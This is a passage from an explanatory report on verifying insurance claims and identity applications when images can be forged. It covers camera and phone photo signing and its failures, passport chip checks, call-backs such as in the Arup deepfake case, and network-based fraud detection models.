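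Later in September, Nikon emailed registered customers to say it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The email, which Nikon Rumors printed in full in *Nikon sent out a new notice*, told them that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers also lost their proof. Nikon had little choice, because signatures on forged and genuine pictures looked the same. It could not keep even the earliest signatures, since the flaw had been there from the first day.

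PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera could keep signing after its certificate was revoked, as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. The software people used to verify C2PA files also didn't check for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's forgeries failed when he switched that check on, but an insurer using the default settings would have kept accepting them.

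Owners could also miss a revocation. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that a camera will keep showing a revoked certificate as valid until someone connects the camera. An honest person could photograph a damaged car, see the signing icon on the display, and only later learn that the signature is worthless.

The service was still unavailable a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released another software update in October 2026, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention the signing function.

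### Compromised phones and stolen keys

Phones have a similar weakness. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that a compromised Android phone can put valid C2PA signatures on AI-generated images. A year earlier, Lynch and Hanna had acknowledged that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and on both having current patches. An insurer can refuse phones that lack recent patches, but that doesn't help against a flaw nobody has patched yet.

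A leaked attestation key is worse than one compromised phone, because the forger no longer needs a phone. Software that holds the key can sign statements for any number of imaginary phones, all apparently genuine and up to date. The forger can also copy and sell the key. Until the issuer revokes the key and the insurer learns of it, the insurer cannot tell these statements from real ones by checking signatures. If the insurer downloads the list of revoked certificates once a week, it may keep trusting the key for up to seven days after the issuer revokes it.

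Revoking a key harms more honest owners when more devices share it. Manufacturers of older Android phones often installed one attestation key in a large batch, sometimes 100,000 phones or more, so that the key couldn't identify an individual owner. If the key leaks from one phone, revoking it also cuts off every honest owner in the batch. These owners can't fix the problem themselves, and the bank's app may show only a message that their phone is not supported.

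Giving each phone its own key solves that problem but makes its owner easier to track. Google's newer system issues certificates to phones over the network, so it can replace them without recalling the phones. The Pixel 10 uses each key and certificate for only one photograph. An insurer that catches a forged photograph therefore can't use its certificate to find others from the same phone.

Apple made a different compromise. Reference images all carry the same Apple signature, so the public can't link two pictures to one phone, but Apple can revoke a single photograph or everything from a particular sensor. Gregory says Apple can revoke everything from a sensor if a series of photographs drifts too far from what Apple's sensors should physically produce. That judgement is probabilistic, so an honest owner with an unusual or damaged camera might conceivably lose the credentials on every picture.

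An insurer can limit the damage by keeping the signed statement and certificates with each claim. If the issuer later revokes a key, the insurer can find the claims that relied on it and examine them in some other way. It shouldn't treat those claims as false, since most of them probably came from honest people.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

The signature scheme is usually the safest part of the system, but a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) makes that less certain. On 5 December, the companies announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

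The statement doesn't name an algorithm, so we don't know whether the weaknesses affect signed photographs or device attestation. Most phones and cameras sign with older schemes, based on elliptic curves or RSA, which the reassurance about post-quantum standards doesn't necessarily cover. But the weaknesses may just as well be in something these devices don't use.

If a weakness in the signature scheme let somebody forge device signatures, it would affect every device using the scheme at once, far more than a leaked key would. This *common-cause failure* could defeat device, app and photograph attestation together. Revoking certificates wouldn't help, because the forger could imitate their replacements too. Manufacturers would have to move to another scheme, which some older hardware might not support. Passport chips also depend on signatures, so a bank that checks both devices and passports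 might be unable to rely on either.

Old photographs could still serve as evidence in that case if a trusted timestamp, made with a scheme that remained secure, showed that their signatures existed before anyone could have forged them. Gregory says Apple designed the signature on its finished reference images to stay secure for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and a bank could reasonably ask its attestation suppliers when they plan to do the same.

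### Who can supply a signed photograph

Apple's mode is optional and works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro, according to The News International's *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security* (2026). The Pixel 10 is also a recent phone. An insurer that required signed photographs today would turn away most honest drivers, based on which phone they could afford.

It could instead accept a signature as helpful evidence without requiring one. Take the earlier illustration of 10,000 claims, of which 9,500 are honest and 500 fraudulent. Suppose that 1% of fraudulent claims come with a signed photograph that fits the story, and let the share of honest claimants who can supply one grow. (These figures are invented.)

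| Honest claims with a signed photo | Fraud among signed claims | Fraud among unsigned claims | Honest claimants without a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 8,550 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 4,750 |
| 95% | 0.06% | 51% | 475 |

Suppose 5% of insurance claims are fraudulent and none of those carry a valid signature. If only 10% of honest claimants can sign their photos, a signature is useful, but a missing one is barely evidence of fraud, because the fraud rate among unsigned claims is only slightly above 5%. If 95% can sign, a missing signature is a strong reason for suspicion, even though almost half of the people without one are honest. They would include people who have old phones, whose phone manufacturer had just revoked a key, or who took the picture with a borrowed phone. So the better the technology works for most customers, the more an insurer needs a decent fallback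 for the rest, such as an inspection in person.

The 1% is also the assumption most likely to fail. Anyone with a suitable phone can photograph a neighbour's dented car, or an old dent on their own, and get a valid signature in seconds. If a fifth of fraudsters did so, the share of fraud among signed claims in the first row would rise from 0.5% to 9.5%, above the 4.5% among unsigned claims.

Apple and Google designed their systems partly to protect photographers who could be in danger if somebody linked them to their pictures. Apple warns that C2PA-based approaches can tie an image to a device or a person, although Google's single-use certificates avoid this. Anonymity matters less in insurance, because a claimant has already given the insurer their name. But the reference image still contains anything the claimant removed from the ordinary picture, such as a child in the back seat or a letter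 on the dashboard. Motion data is also sensitive, because the best method in the selfie study could recognise participants from how they handled the phone, with an error rate of about 1% within a single session.

Finally, signed capture gives companies that have no part in the claim some control over the insurer's decision. Apple and Google decide which phones qualify, and they and other manufacturers decide when to revoke a key and how long to support an old model. Outside experts can inspect the software Apple uses to develop a digital negative, but not the AI model used to detect fraud. An insurer can choose how much weight to give a signature, but has little say over whether an honest customer's phone can still produce one next year.

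## What can be confirmed without relying on the applicant's evidence?

An insurer can check whether a garage issued an invoice by calling the garage, without needing a signed photograph of the invoice. This is an out-of-band check, which gets confirmation from whoever holds the record, such as the garage for its invoices or the passport office for its passports, instead of relying on an image. Better image generators don't change the garage's answer. The check can still fail if the insurer reaches the wrong garage, the garage's records are wrong, or somebody there is willing to lie.

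### A different source, or only a different channel

After the driver with the crushed door sends photographs through an app, the insurer might telephone to ask about the damage. The call might catch somebody claiming in another person's name, but it can't show whether the damage is real, because the driver is still the only person vouching for it. Calling the number printed on the invoice doesn't provide an independent check either, because anyone who forged the invoice would also have chosen the number.

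| Check | Who vouches for the fact | Who chose the route | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the driver about the photographs | The driver | The driver | A consistent story |
| Ring the number on the invoice | Whoever answers | The driver | A second phone |
| Ring the garage on a number the insurer already holds | The garage | The insurer | An accomplice at the garage |
| Read a passport's chip | The issuing state | The applicant | The passport itself, or a copy if the bank doesn't test for one |

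The passport reaches the bank through the applicant, a route no more trustworthy than an email attachment, but the issuing state's signature lets the bank detect any change. A verifier can therefore either ask the source by a route it trusts or accept a statement the source has signed. With a signed statement, the passport office also doesn't learn where each citizen banks.

Contact details found outside the application may still come from a forger, because businesses often supply their own entries in registers and online maps. Someone who invents a garage can list a phone number for it there too. A number the insurer has used for years is therefore safer than a newly found one.

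### Reading a passport chip

Identity checks can use signed sources more easily than claims can, because many states already put signed data in passports. The rules come from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. ICAO's *Security Mechanisms for MRTDs*, part of its standard for machine-readable travel documents, sets out the cryptography. Adapted to a bank's phone app, the procedure has five steps:

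1. The app photographs the passport's data page. The lines of characters at the bottom supply the key that opens the chip.
2. The app reads the holder's details and portrait, together with a signed list of hashes, one for each group of data.
3. The bank recomputes the hashes, checks the signature against the issuing state's certificates, and makes sure the state hasn't revoked them.
4. The bank sends the chip a fresh random number of 8 bytes. The chip signs it with a private key kept in its secure memory, and the bank checks the result with a public key that the state's signature covers.
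5. The bank compares the printed page with the chip's data, and the chip's portrait with the applicant's live face.

The third step, called passive authentication, detects altered data, such as a swapped portrait. But a perfect copy of the data passes, and Inverid, which sells chip-reading software, says making one is trivial. Anyone who has read a victim's chip, such as a dishonest hotel clerk, could replay the data to one bank after another.

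The copy fails the fourth step, active authentication, because it lacks the private key. As in device attestation, the random number prevents the reuse of old answers.

Some chips use a different test, called chip authentication, based on Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The chip holds a secret *a* and a public value *A* = *g*ᵃ, which the state has signed. The bank picks a random *b* and sends *B* = *g*ᵇ. Both can then compute the same shared key:

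*B*ᵃ = *A*ᵇ = *g*ᵃᵇ

A copied chip has *A* but not *a*, so it can't compute the key or continue the encrypted conversation. The test also protects the holder's privacy, because the bank could have produced the whole exchange by itself, and a record of it therefore can't prove to anyone else that the passport was there.

States must sign the data on every passport chip but may choose whether to include a test for copied chips, according to ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements*. A bank that accepts all chip passports therefore checks some applicants much less rigorously than others.

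ICAO wrote these procedures for border control, where an officer can handle the passport. In a remote check, the applicant's phone carries every message between the chip and the bank. An app on a compromised phone could report success without reading any chip, so the bank's own server should choose the random number and verify the answer. Even then, a forger's phone could relay the messages to a genuine passport held by an accomplice elsewhere, so the bank can confirm that the real chip took part but not that it was with the applicant.

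More than 140 states and other bodies issue chip passports, and over 1 billion are in circulation, according to ICAO's *ePassport Basics*. To check one, a bank needs the issuer's certificates. ICAO runs a directory for exchanging these certificates. It had 111 members when Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport* was published, so about 30 or more issuers were outside it. Their certificates may be available elsewhere, but somebody has to find them and decide whether to trust them.

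IDnow's *AutoIdent NFC* lists the documents that the company's product supports, with 381 entries for passports, identity cards and European residence permits. It separates documents that the product can fully verify from those whose chips have missing certificates, those whose chips it can read but not verify, and those with no chip. Data from an unverifiable chip should count for little more than data the applicant typed.

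### Whose passport is it?

A stolen passport passes every cryptographic test, so NIST recommends different defences for different frauds. It recommends checking details with authoritative sources to catch invented people. Its list for identity theft includes comparing the applicant's face with the document, testing for a live person, and contacting the real owner through a separate channel. Both lists include a check against death records, since fraudsters also use the names of dead people.

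The chip improves the face comparison. The bank gets a signed digital portrait instead of a phone photograph of a small printed picture, so a forger can't blend in their own features without detection, as the Hong Kong group did with stolen identity cards. But the signature covers only the portrait, and an injection attack can still replace the live selfie.

Requiring applicants to scan their document's chip would probably have stopped much of the ABN AMRO fraud, because the fraudster relied on copies of his victims' documents, and a photograph of a passport can't produce the chip's response to a challenge. This assumes that the victims' documents had chips that could be tested for copying, and that the bank wouldn't have let him upload a photograph instead if he claimed the chip didn't work.

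Two cases remain difficult. If a passport office accepts an application photo that merges two people's faces, it will sign a portrait that either person can match. And someone who sells their identity will present their own passport and face, then hand over the account to the buyer.

### Mobile driving licences

A mobile driving licence, stored in a phone app, works much like a passport chip. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5, the licensing agency signs a separate hash for each item, such as name, date of birth and portrait, along with the holder's phone's public key. The phone signs part of each exchange with the matching private key, so a copy of the data is useless on another device.

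Hashing each item separately lets the holder share some and withhold others. A shop can check the agency's signature and learn that a customer is over 18 without seeing their address.

But the phone's signature shows only that the enrolled phone took part. Someone else, such as a partner who knows the passcode, might have unlocked it. Worse, an impostor who persuades the agency to put a victim's licence on the wrong phone gets a genuine credential, and every bank that checks it will find a valid signature. With a wallet, the difficult identity check happens when the agency issues the credential. That is an improvement if the agency checks more carefully than a bank would, but a mistake by the agency affects everyone who relies on the credential.

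### The EU wallet in late 2026

The European Union is trying to extend this kind of credential across its member states. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app that will hold identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, backed by state registers. Each state was due to offer one by 24 December 2026.

Most EU countries will miss the deadline for launching a digital identity wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September. On 2 December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the launch was likely in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). An unofficial tracker, *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity*, lists four countries as live and five as testing.

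These accounts may use different definitions of a finished wallet. A country can release an app before anyone certifies its security, and Ozols said that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had said no wallet was deployed or certified in early 2026. A bank mainly needs to know which wallets it can safely rely on, and it can't learn that from a count of launches.

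Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, according to its digital ministry, BMDS. It has allocated €79.3 million to the project through 2026. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that the first version will handle identification and credentials, but not payments or legally binding electronic signatures. It also cites a survey in which 51% of French and German consumers had never heard of the wallet.

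Banks will still need methods other than digital wallets for years. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), explains that people don't have to use one. The unofficial tracker lists about December 2027 as the expected date when banks must start accepting wallets, but describes it as unconfirmed.

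The Commission decided that states must include a photo in the wallet but that citizens may opt out of storing it. Opting out protects privacy, but it leaves a bank with no signed portrait to compare with the person's face, so the bank must rely on the phone's lock.

The other choice is how people get a wallet. A clause in Germany's draft law would let the ministry approve new ways of verifying identity without a vote in parliament, and critics fear that it could bring back identification by video call. If someone used a deepfake to pass a video check, the state would issue them a wallet with a valid signature.

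Signed credentials also create a privacy risk. A study for Germany's consumer federation found that services could pool the credentials they receive and track a person across services.

### Asking for a record

When there is no signed credential, the bank can query a record directly. It might ask the licensing agency whether a licence number, name and date of birth belong together, and the agency would answer yes or no. But records contain mistakes, and criminals already have huge amounts of stolen data.

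Checking applicants' details against records can catch most invented identities, but it doesn't distinguish impersonators from honest applicants. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 9,500 are honest, 250 have invented an identity and 250 are using somebody else's. The records match 97% of the honest applicants. The rest don't match because they have moved or married, or because a clerk made a typing error. The records match 2% of the invented identities and 97% of the impersonators, who copied their details from real documents.

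| Applicant | Number | Match | No match | Likelihood ratio of a match, honest against this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,500 | 9,215 | 285 | – |
| Invented identity | 250 | 5 | 245 | 48.5 |
| Stolen identity | 250 | About 242 | About 8 | 1 |

The query reliably exposes invented people but cannot detect impersonators. The objection is therefore right about a bank that treats matching data as proof of who is applying, but a bank can still use the query to establish that the claimed person exists. More than half of the 538 applicants without a match are honest, so it is better to ask for something else, such as a chip passport or a branch visit, than to refuse them all.

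*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), NIST's current rules for identity proofing, makes the same distinction for Social Security numbers. A provider may collect the number to work out which person an applicant claims to be, but knowing it doesn't count as evidence of identity. Questions about old addresses or loans have a similar weakness, since a thief with the victim's file may answer them better than the victim can.

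Bank records can be used to test whether the applicant controls an account, as well as what the applicant knows. The new bank might send a penny to an account in the applicant's name at another bank, with a random reference that the applicant has to report back. Somebody who only has a stolen passport scan can't see the reference. But the test fails if the other bank opened the account for an impostor. The fraudster in the ABN AMRO case could have used any of the accounts opened there to pass this test elsewhere.

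### Confirming a motor claim

Nobody signs a dent, so an insurer has to piece together confirmation from people and organisations that each know part of the story.

| Check | What it can confirm | How a fraudster gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the garage | The garage issued this invoice for this car | Recruit somebody at the garage, or set up a false one |
| Telematics (a device or app that records driving) | The car was there and recorded a jolt | Stage a real collision, or tamper with the app |
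| Weather records | Hail fell there that day | Find a storm first, then claim for old dents |
| Police records | Somebody reported the incident | Make a false report |
| Purchase records | A shop sold the item to this person | Return it for a refund, keep it hidden, or invent the shop |
| Engineer's visit | This car has this damage | Show old or deliberate damage, or bribe the engineer |
| Payment direct to the repairer | The claimant never receives the cash | Split the money with the garage, or pose as one |

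If the handler calls the garage and asks what work it did on that registration number, when, and at what price, the garage has to look up its own record. If the submitted invoice was inflated, its price won't match the one the garage gives. A busy receptionist may simply agree if the handler instead asks, "Did you invoice £1,800 for this car?"

Even a well-run call to a garage can fail if someone there is colluding with the claimant. Suppose honest garages confirm 95% of genuine invoices, and a false invoice is confirmed only if the claimant has an accomplice. If 5% of false claims involve accomplices, a genuine invoice is 19 times as likely to be confirmed as a false one. If half of them do, it is only 1.9 times as likely. But an accomplice still wants a share of the money and may confess, even now that image generators can fake the evidence. A driver hoping to add £600 to a bill has little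 to offer a garage that could lose its business.

Inventing a repair garage may have become easier, because a fraudster can register a company, generate a website and have a synthetic voice answer the phone. The insurer should look for things that take longer to fake, such as premises that somebody has visited or years of invoices for other insurers' customers.

Public records are a weaker check on false claims than they seem, because a dishonest claimant can read them too. A claimant who invents a hailstorm will fail a weather check, but one who looks up last month's storms will pick a date that passes. A police record may add even less. If the officer never saw the car and only wrote down the driver's account, the insurer is still relying on the driver's word.

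Telematics has a similar problem when it runs on the claimant's own phone, because the data is only as reliable as the phone's device attestation. A box that the insurer installed is better evidence, but it may not record a slow scrape in a car park, so the lack of a recorded jolt is only weak evidence against the driver.

An engineer who inspects the vehicle in person doesn't have to rely on images that could be forged, and can look for rust in a dent that is supposed to be a week old. A repair shop's examination, as in Manitoba, provides some of the same checks at no extra trouble to the driver, but it is less useful if the shop gains from finding more damage.

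Paying the garage directly doesn't verify the damage, but drivers have less reason to fake a crushed door if they can't pocket the money. Some will still want a free respray. Direct payment also creates a new risk, because a forger can pose as the garage and email the insurer new bank details. The insurer should confirm any such change by calling the number it already had for the garage.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the amount at stake. If a check costs *c* and catches a share *k* of false claims worth *L* each, it pays for itself when the chance that a claim is false exceeds

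*c* / (*k* × *L*).

For the £1,800 claim, a £5 call that catches half of false claims is worth making if more than about 0.6% of claims are false. A £100 visit that catches 90% needs a rate above 6.2%. With the earlier assumption that 5% of claims are false, the insurer should call every garage but visit only the cars that already look suspicious. For an £18,000 claim, the threshold for a visit drops to 0.6%. (The costs and catch rates are invented, and the sum leaves out the claimant's time.)

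Calling a garage takes time as well as money. Zurich promises to pay small claims on the day the invoice arrives, which leaves only a few hours for the call, and the garage may be closed or refuse to discuss a customer. The insurer could get the driver's written permission for the call when the claim comes in, or pay small claims first and call a random sample of garages afterwards.

### Codes and hijacked numbers

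A bank can also use an independent route to contact the person the applicant claims to be. It might send a random code to that person's phone or home and ask the applicant to enter it. Temoshok and colleagues require at least six random digits and set a maximum lifetime for codes sent by each route. The bank must cancel a code once somebody has used it.

| Where the bank sends the code | Longest time it may stay valid |
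|---|---|
| Validated phone number | 10 minutes |
| Validated email address | 24 hours |
| Validated postal address in the contiguous United States | 21 days |
| Validated postal address elsewhere | 30 days |

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the bank allows five guesses per application, the chance rises to one in 200,000, and a script that opened 200,000 applications would succeed about once on average. The bank therefore has to limit applications as well as guesses.

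If the applicant typed the phone number into the form, the code only proves that the applicant owns a phone, and this is usually a greater danger than someone guessing the code. The code is evidence of identity only if the bank gets the number from a record that links it to the real person. Temoshok and colleagues allow codes sent to a phone or postal address to verify identity at the lower two of NIST's three levels of assurance, but not codes sent by email.

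The bank may call the right number and still reach a fraudster. In number hijacking, often called SIM swapping, a fraudster persuades or bribes a phone company's employee to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. The victim's phone loses its signal, and the fraudster receives the bank's calls and codes. Call forwarding can have the same effect. A ten-minute limit doesn't help, because the fraudster hijacks the number before requesting the code. The bank can ask the phone company whether the number has recently moved to a new SIM card, but many honest people change their SIM cards when they buy a phone.

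Many fraudsters can get the code without hijacking anything, by ringing the victim, pretending to be the bank and asking for it. The victim has a chance to spot the fraud if the message names the action, such as "This code opens a new account". The separate notice that NIST requires after a successful identity check gives the victim another chance, and it must explain how to dispute the check.

A code sent by post is harder for someone in another country to intercept, but the letter can take days to arrive, and a relative or neighbour may open it first. This check also fails for people who have just moved. A bank could open the account at once and block large transfers until the customer enters the code, so honest customers would wait only to make those transfers.

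### Would a call-back have saved Arup?

The British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in early 2024 after an employee confirmed a payment request with the wrong people. CNN reported the Hong Kong police's account that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The employee, who worked in finance in Hong Kong, had received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing.

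The fraudsters settled those doubts with a video call in which they faked the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

The message and the video call came through different channels, but the fraudsters controlled both. They also supplied all the familiar faces on the call, so the apparent agreement among them was not independent confirmation. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from Arup's own directory would very probably have ended the fraud before the first transfer. Checking with head office exposed the fraud, but only after money had been transferred.

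The call-back could still have failed if the fraudsters had hijacked the officer's number or had help inside the company. A more ordinary risk is that nobody would have made the call. The request was supposed to be secret, Britain is seven or eight hours behind Hong Kong, and by the end of the video call the employee no longer felt any doubt. A rule to call back when something seems suspicious would therefore not have helped. The rule would have to apply to every large payment to a new account, and the bank or payment system would have to hold the money until a second person had made the call.

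## What can statistical fraud models find when each item looks genuine?

Insurers use statistical fraud models to find connections between claims. This can work even when every photograph and document is a perfect forgery, because it doesn't depend on flaws in any single item. For example, calling a garage won't expose a false invoice if the garage is part of the fraud. But few garages would risk their business for one claim, and after ten false invoices the insurer has ten claims involving the same garage, a connection that a model can find.

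### Why fraudsters repeat themselves

Image generators have made pictures almost free, but a fraudster still needs a phone, a bank account for the payout and often an accomplice. Reusing these spreads their cost, but it also means the same phone, account or accomplice appears in several files.

| Pattern | Why fraudsters produce it | Why honest people may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same invoice layout or photograph in unrelated claims | One template is less work than forty | Many garages use the same billing software |
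| Several applicants using one phone or payout account | Phones and accounts cost money | Families share them, and carers help with forms |
| A burst of applications within an hour | A script runs, or a gang exploits a weakness before the bank fixes it | The bank has just advertised |
| A claim days after the policy began | The claimant bought the policy in order to claim | Bad luck |
| The same garage, lawyer and witnesses in many claims | Accomplices are hard to recruit | A small town has one garage |

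### From features to an investigation

An insurer first turns each claim into *features*, which are numbers or categories that software can compare. For the driver with the crushed door, these might include the age of the policy, the repair price relative to similar repairs, and how many other claims name the same payout account. A model then combines the features into a score.

An anomaly model scores each claim by how unusual it is, so it needs no record of past fraud. But Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* that some frauds look ordinary and many odd claims are honest. They add that anomaly models often do worse than supervised models, which learn from past claims investigators have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Gradient-boosted decision trees suit many insurers'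 data. This method builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The insurer must then decide which scores justify an investigation. If the scores are accurate probabilities, it can use the break-even rule for out-of-band checks. For a £100 engineer's visit and an £1,800 claim, the threshold is 6.2%. An insurer with only enough engineers for 300 visits would instead investigate the 300 claims with the highest scores. The engineer inspects the car, someone calls the garage, and the insurer adds the result to the training data.

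### How a network exposes a ring

Claims can also be drawn as a network. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (Campo and Antonio, 2023) represents claims as one set of points and the people and firms involved as another, with a line joining each claim to each of its parties. Fraudulent claims tend to connect to other fraudulent claims, which network researchers call homophily.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, spread evenly over 400 garages and 400 law firms, so each garage and each firm handles 25. A fraud ring files six of the claims. The six claimants have different names, cars, phones and bank accounts, and their photographs are flawless. A handler who reviews the files one at a time has no reason to object to any of them.

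All six, however, used the same garage and the same law firm. If claimants chose the two independently, a given garage and law firm would share about 0.06 claims on average (25 × 25 / 10,000). The chance that any of the 160,000 possible pairs would share six or more is roughly one in 80,000. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but there may be an innocent cause, such as the garage recommending the law firm next door.

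A past discovery of fraud can help to separate the two explanations. Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, linked claims to policyholders, brokers, experts and garages, and used an algorithm called BiRank to spread suspicion outwards from known frauds. In a simplified version, a known fraud has a score of 1 and every other claim starts at 0. Each party's score is the average for its claims, and each claim's new score is the average for its parties. If an engineer has already exposed one of the six claims, the garage and the law firm each score 1/25 = 0.04. One round of the calculation gives these results:

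| Claims | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the ring (same garage and law firm) | 5 | (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) / 3 = 0.027 |
| Same garage or same law firm, but not both | 38 | (0.04 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.013 |
| No link to the known fraud | 9,956 | 0 |

The zero in the first two rows is the claimant's own score. The five remaining ring members now rank above everyone else, although their own files have not changed. If investigators confirm a second false claim, the scores of the other four double. The real algorithm weights the links somewhat differently and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues then gave the network scores to a supervised model along with ordinary features of each claim, and the combination detected motor fraud better. Their network included the insurer's other lines of business, so a false home claim could raise the score of a motor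 claim.

Software can also search a network without a known fraud or a fixed pattern to look for. *Odin* (Kizito and Nyambere, 2026) describes a program that follows chains of links from chosen starting points and ranks the chains. It favours those that pass through a person or firm connecting otherwise separate groups, which in an insurance network could be an assessor or a repairer. On hospital records, its 50 top-ranked chains covered 90% of the patterns that experts had labelled. An exhaustive search covered 95% but took 47 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the program. Both researchers work for the company that makes the software. An unusual connection can give investigators a lead but doesn't prove fraud.

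### How well do the models work?

Two measures matter most to an insurer. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, and *recall* is the share of frauds that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case usually raises recall and reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of fraud in the test data.

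Vandervorst and colleagues tested models on real data from the insurer Allianz, covering about 1.6 million Belgian companies and as many administrators (directors and other officers). The fraud was lying to get cover or a lower premium. They trained the models on one period and tested them on cases that investigators labelled in the next period. They also tested them on a public dataset of healthcare providers.

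| Test data | Fraud among labelled cases | AUC-PR without network features | AUC-PR with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian companies | 53% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Their administrators | 27% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Healthcare providers | 8% | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Network features helped most with administrators, about whom the insurer knew only an age band and gender. They added little for companies, whose details, especially their legal form, were already informative. So if AI makes the contents of claims less informative, connections between claims should become relatively more valuable, though this experiment didn't test that.

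The precision figures also may not hold across the whole network, because investigators found fraud in about half of the companies they examined, while known frauds made up only 0.34% of all companies. Suppose that, at some threshold, 80% of flagged companies in the test are fraudulent. Being flagged then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, and if the same ratio held for every company in the network, only about 1.2% of those flagged would be frauds. The true figure is probably higher, because the honest companies in the test had looked suspicious enough to investigate, and ordinary ones should be easier to clear. Estimating how much higher would require investigating some ordinary companies.

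Benchmarks with artificial fraud give better results. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tested methods on data containing planted fraud rings. When each method could wrongly flag 1% of legitimate cases, fixed rules found 32% of the rings, a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) found 52%, and a graph model found 69%. At 5%, the graph model found 85%. The study's main model had an AUC-PR of 0.947 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.1%, which means both were above 92%. These results are far better than the Belgian result, but the researchers chose the patterns that planted rings follow and know where every fraud is.

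Larger fraud rings can be harder to find. In *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH*, Sajja (2026) simulated several kinds of ring on a travel platform. Models detected account-takeover rings at most sizes, but were much worse at finding large "ghost hotel" rings than smaller ones. Sajja kept each ring entirely in either the training or the test data, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising the remaining members of a ring it had already learned.

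### What insurers share in Australia and Britain

A fraud ring can evade all these models by filing one claim with each of six insurers, because no insurer then has two claims to connect. Wood's *Sword of Damocles falls* reports that Australian fraudsters have long reused the same vehicles and damage photographs at different companies. Combined records from several insurers showed that one claimant had reported 41 lightning strikes on the same house.

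In November 2025, the Insurance Council of Australia, whose members make up about 85% of the country's general insurance industry, announced a national platform for detecting insurance fraud. The council's *ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection* (2025) says insurers will use it to share fraud patterns, receive alerts and coordinate investigations, starting with motor claims. Wood reports that a shared analytics product is now spreading to pet, travel and home contents insurance. Insurers had often cited the Privacy Act as a reason not to share, but Andrew Gill, who runs the council's fraud unit, says the law allows sharing on certain terms.

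Wood also reports that Australian insurers detect fraud in about 1% of claims, compared with 5% in Britain, and infers that much fraud goes unnoticed. That is plausible, but the countries may also differ in how much fraud they have or how they count it. Totals within Australia are hard to compare too. Wood puts detected motor, home and contents fraud at about A$250 million in the latest year, while the Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance industry boosts fight against fraud and scams* (2024) gives A$560 million for motor and property in 2023.

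British insurers have several shared databases. The Claims and Underwriting Exchange records all reported motor, personal injury and household claims, with claimants' names and addresses, and organisations must contribute claims data to get access, according to MIB's *Resources for insurers and brokers*. The Insurance Fraud Bureau, an industry body, runs three more, which CIR's *IFB to streamline counter-fraud data resources* describes:

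- IFB Exploration analyses insurers' ordinary transactions for suspicious networks.
- The Insurance Fraud Intelligence Hub flags suspected fraud.
- The Insurance Fraud Register lists confirmed fraud.

The bureau planned to merge all three into one platform in 2026. The distinction between suspected and confirmed fraud would still matter after the merger, because without it one insurer's unproven suspicion could count against an honest customer at every other insurer.

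Another option for smaller insurers is the Insurance Fraud Investigators Group, a separate non-profit body whose members can use its platform to compare new claims and policies with intelligence from other members. Verisk built the platform, and its *Connecting the dots* says the platform saved one insurer £500,000 in a single case.

### What the models miss

Insurers investigate only a small share of claims, and a supervised model learns only from the results. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 500 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are false: 200 staged collisions and 300 exaggerated repairs. The insurer investigates 500 claims that look like staged collisions, and finds 150 staged collisions and 5 exaggerated repairs. Exaggerated repairs then make up 3% of the fraud in its records, but 60% of the actual fraud. A model trained on these records will direct investigators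 to more staged collisions, and the results will appear to confirm that choice each time the model is retrained.

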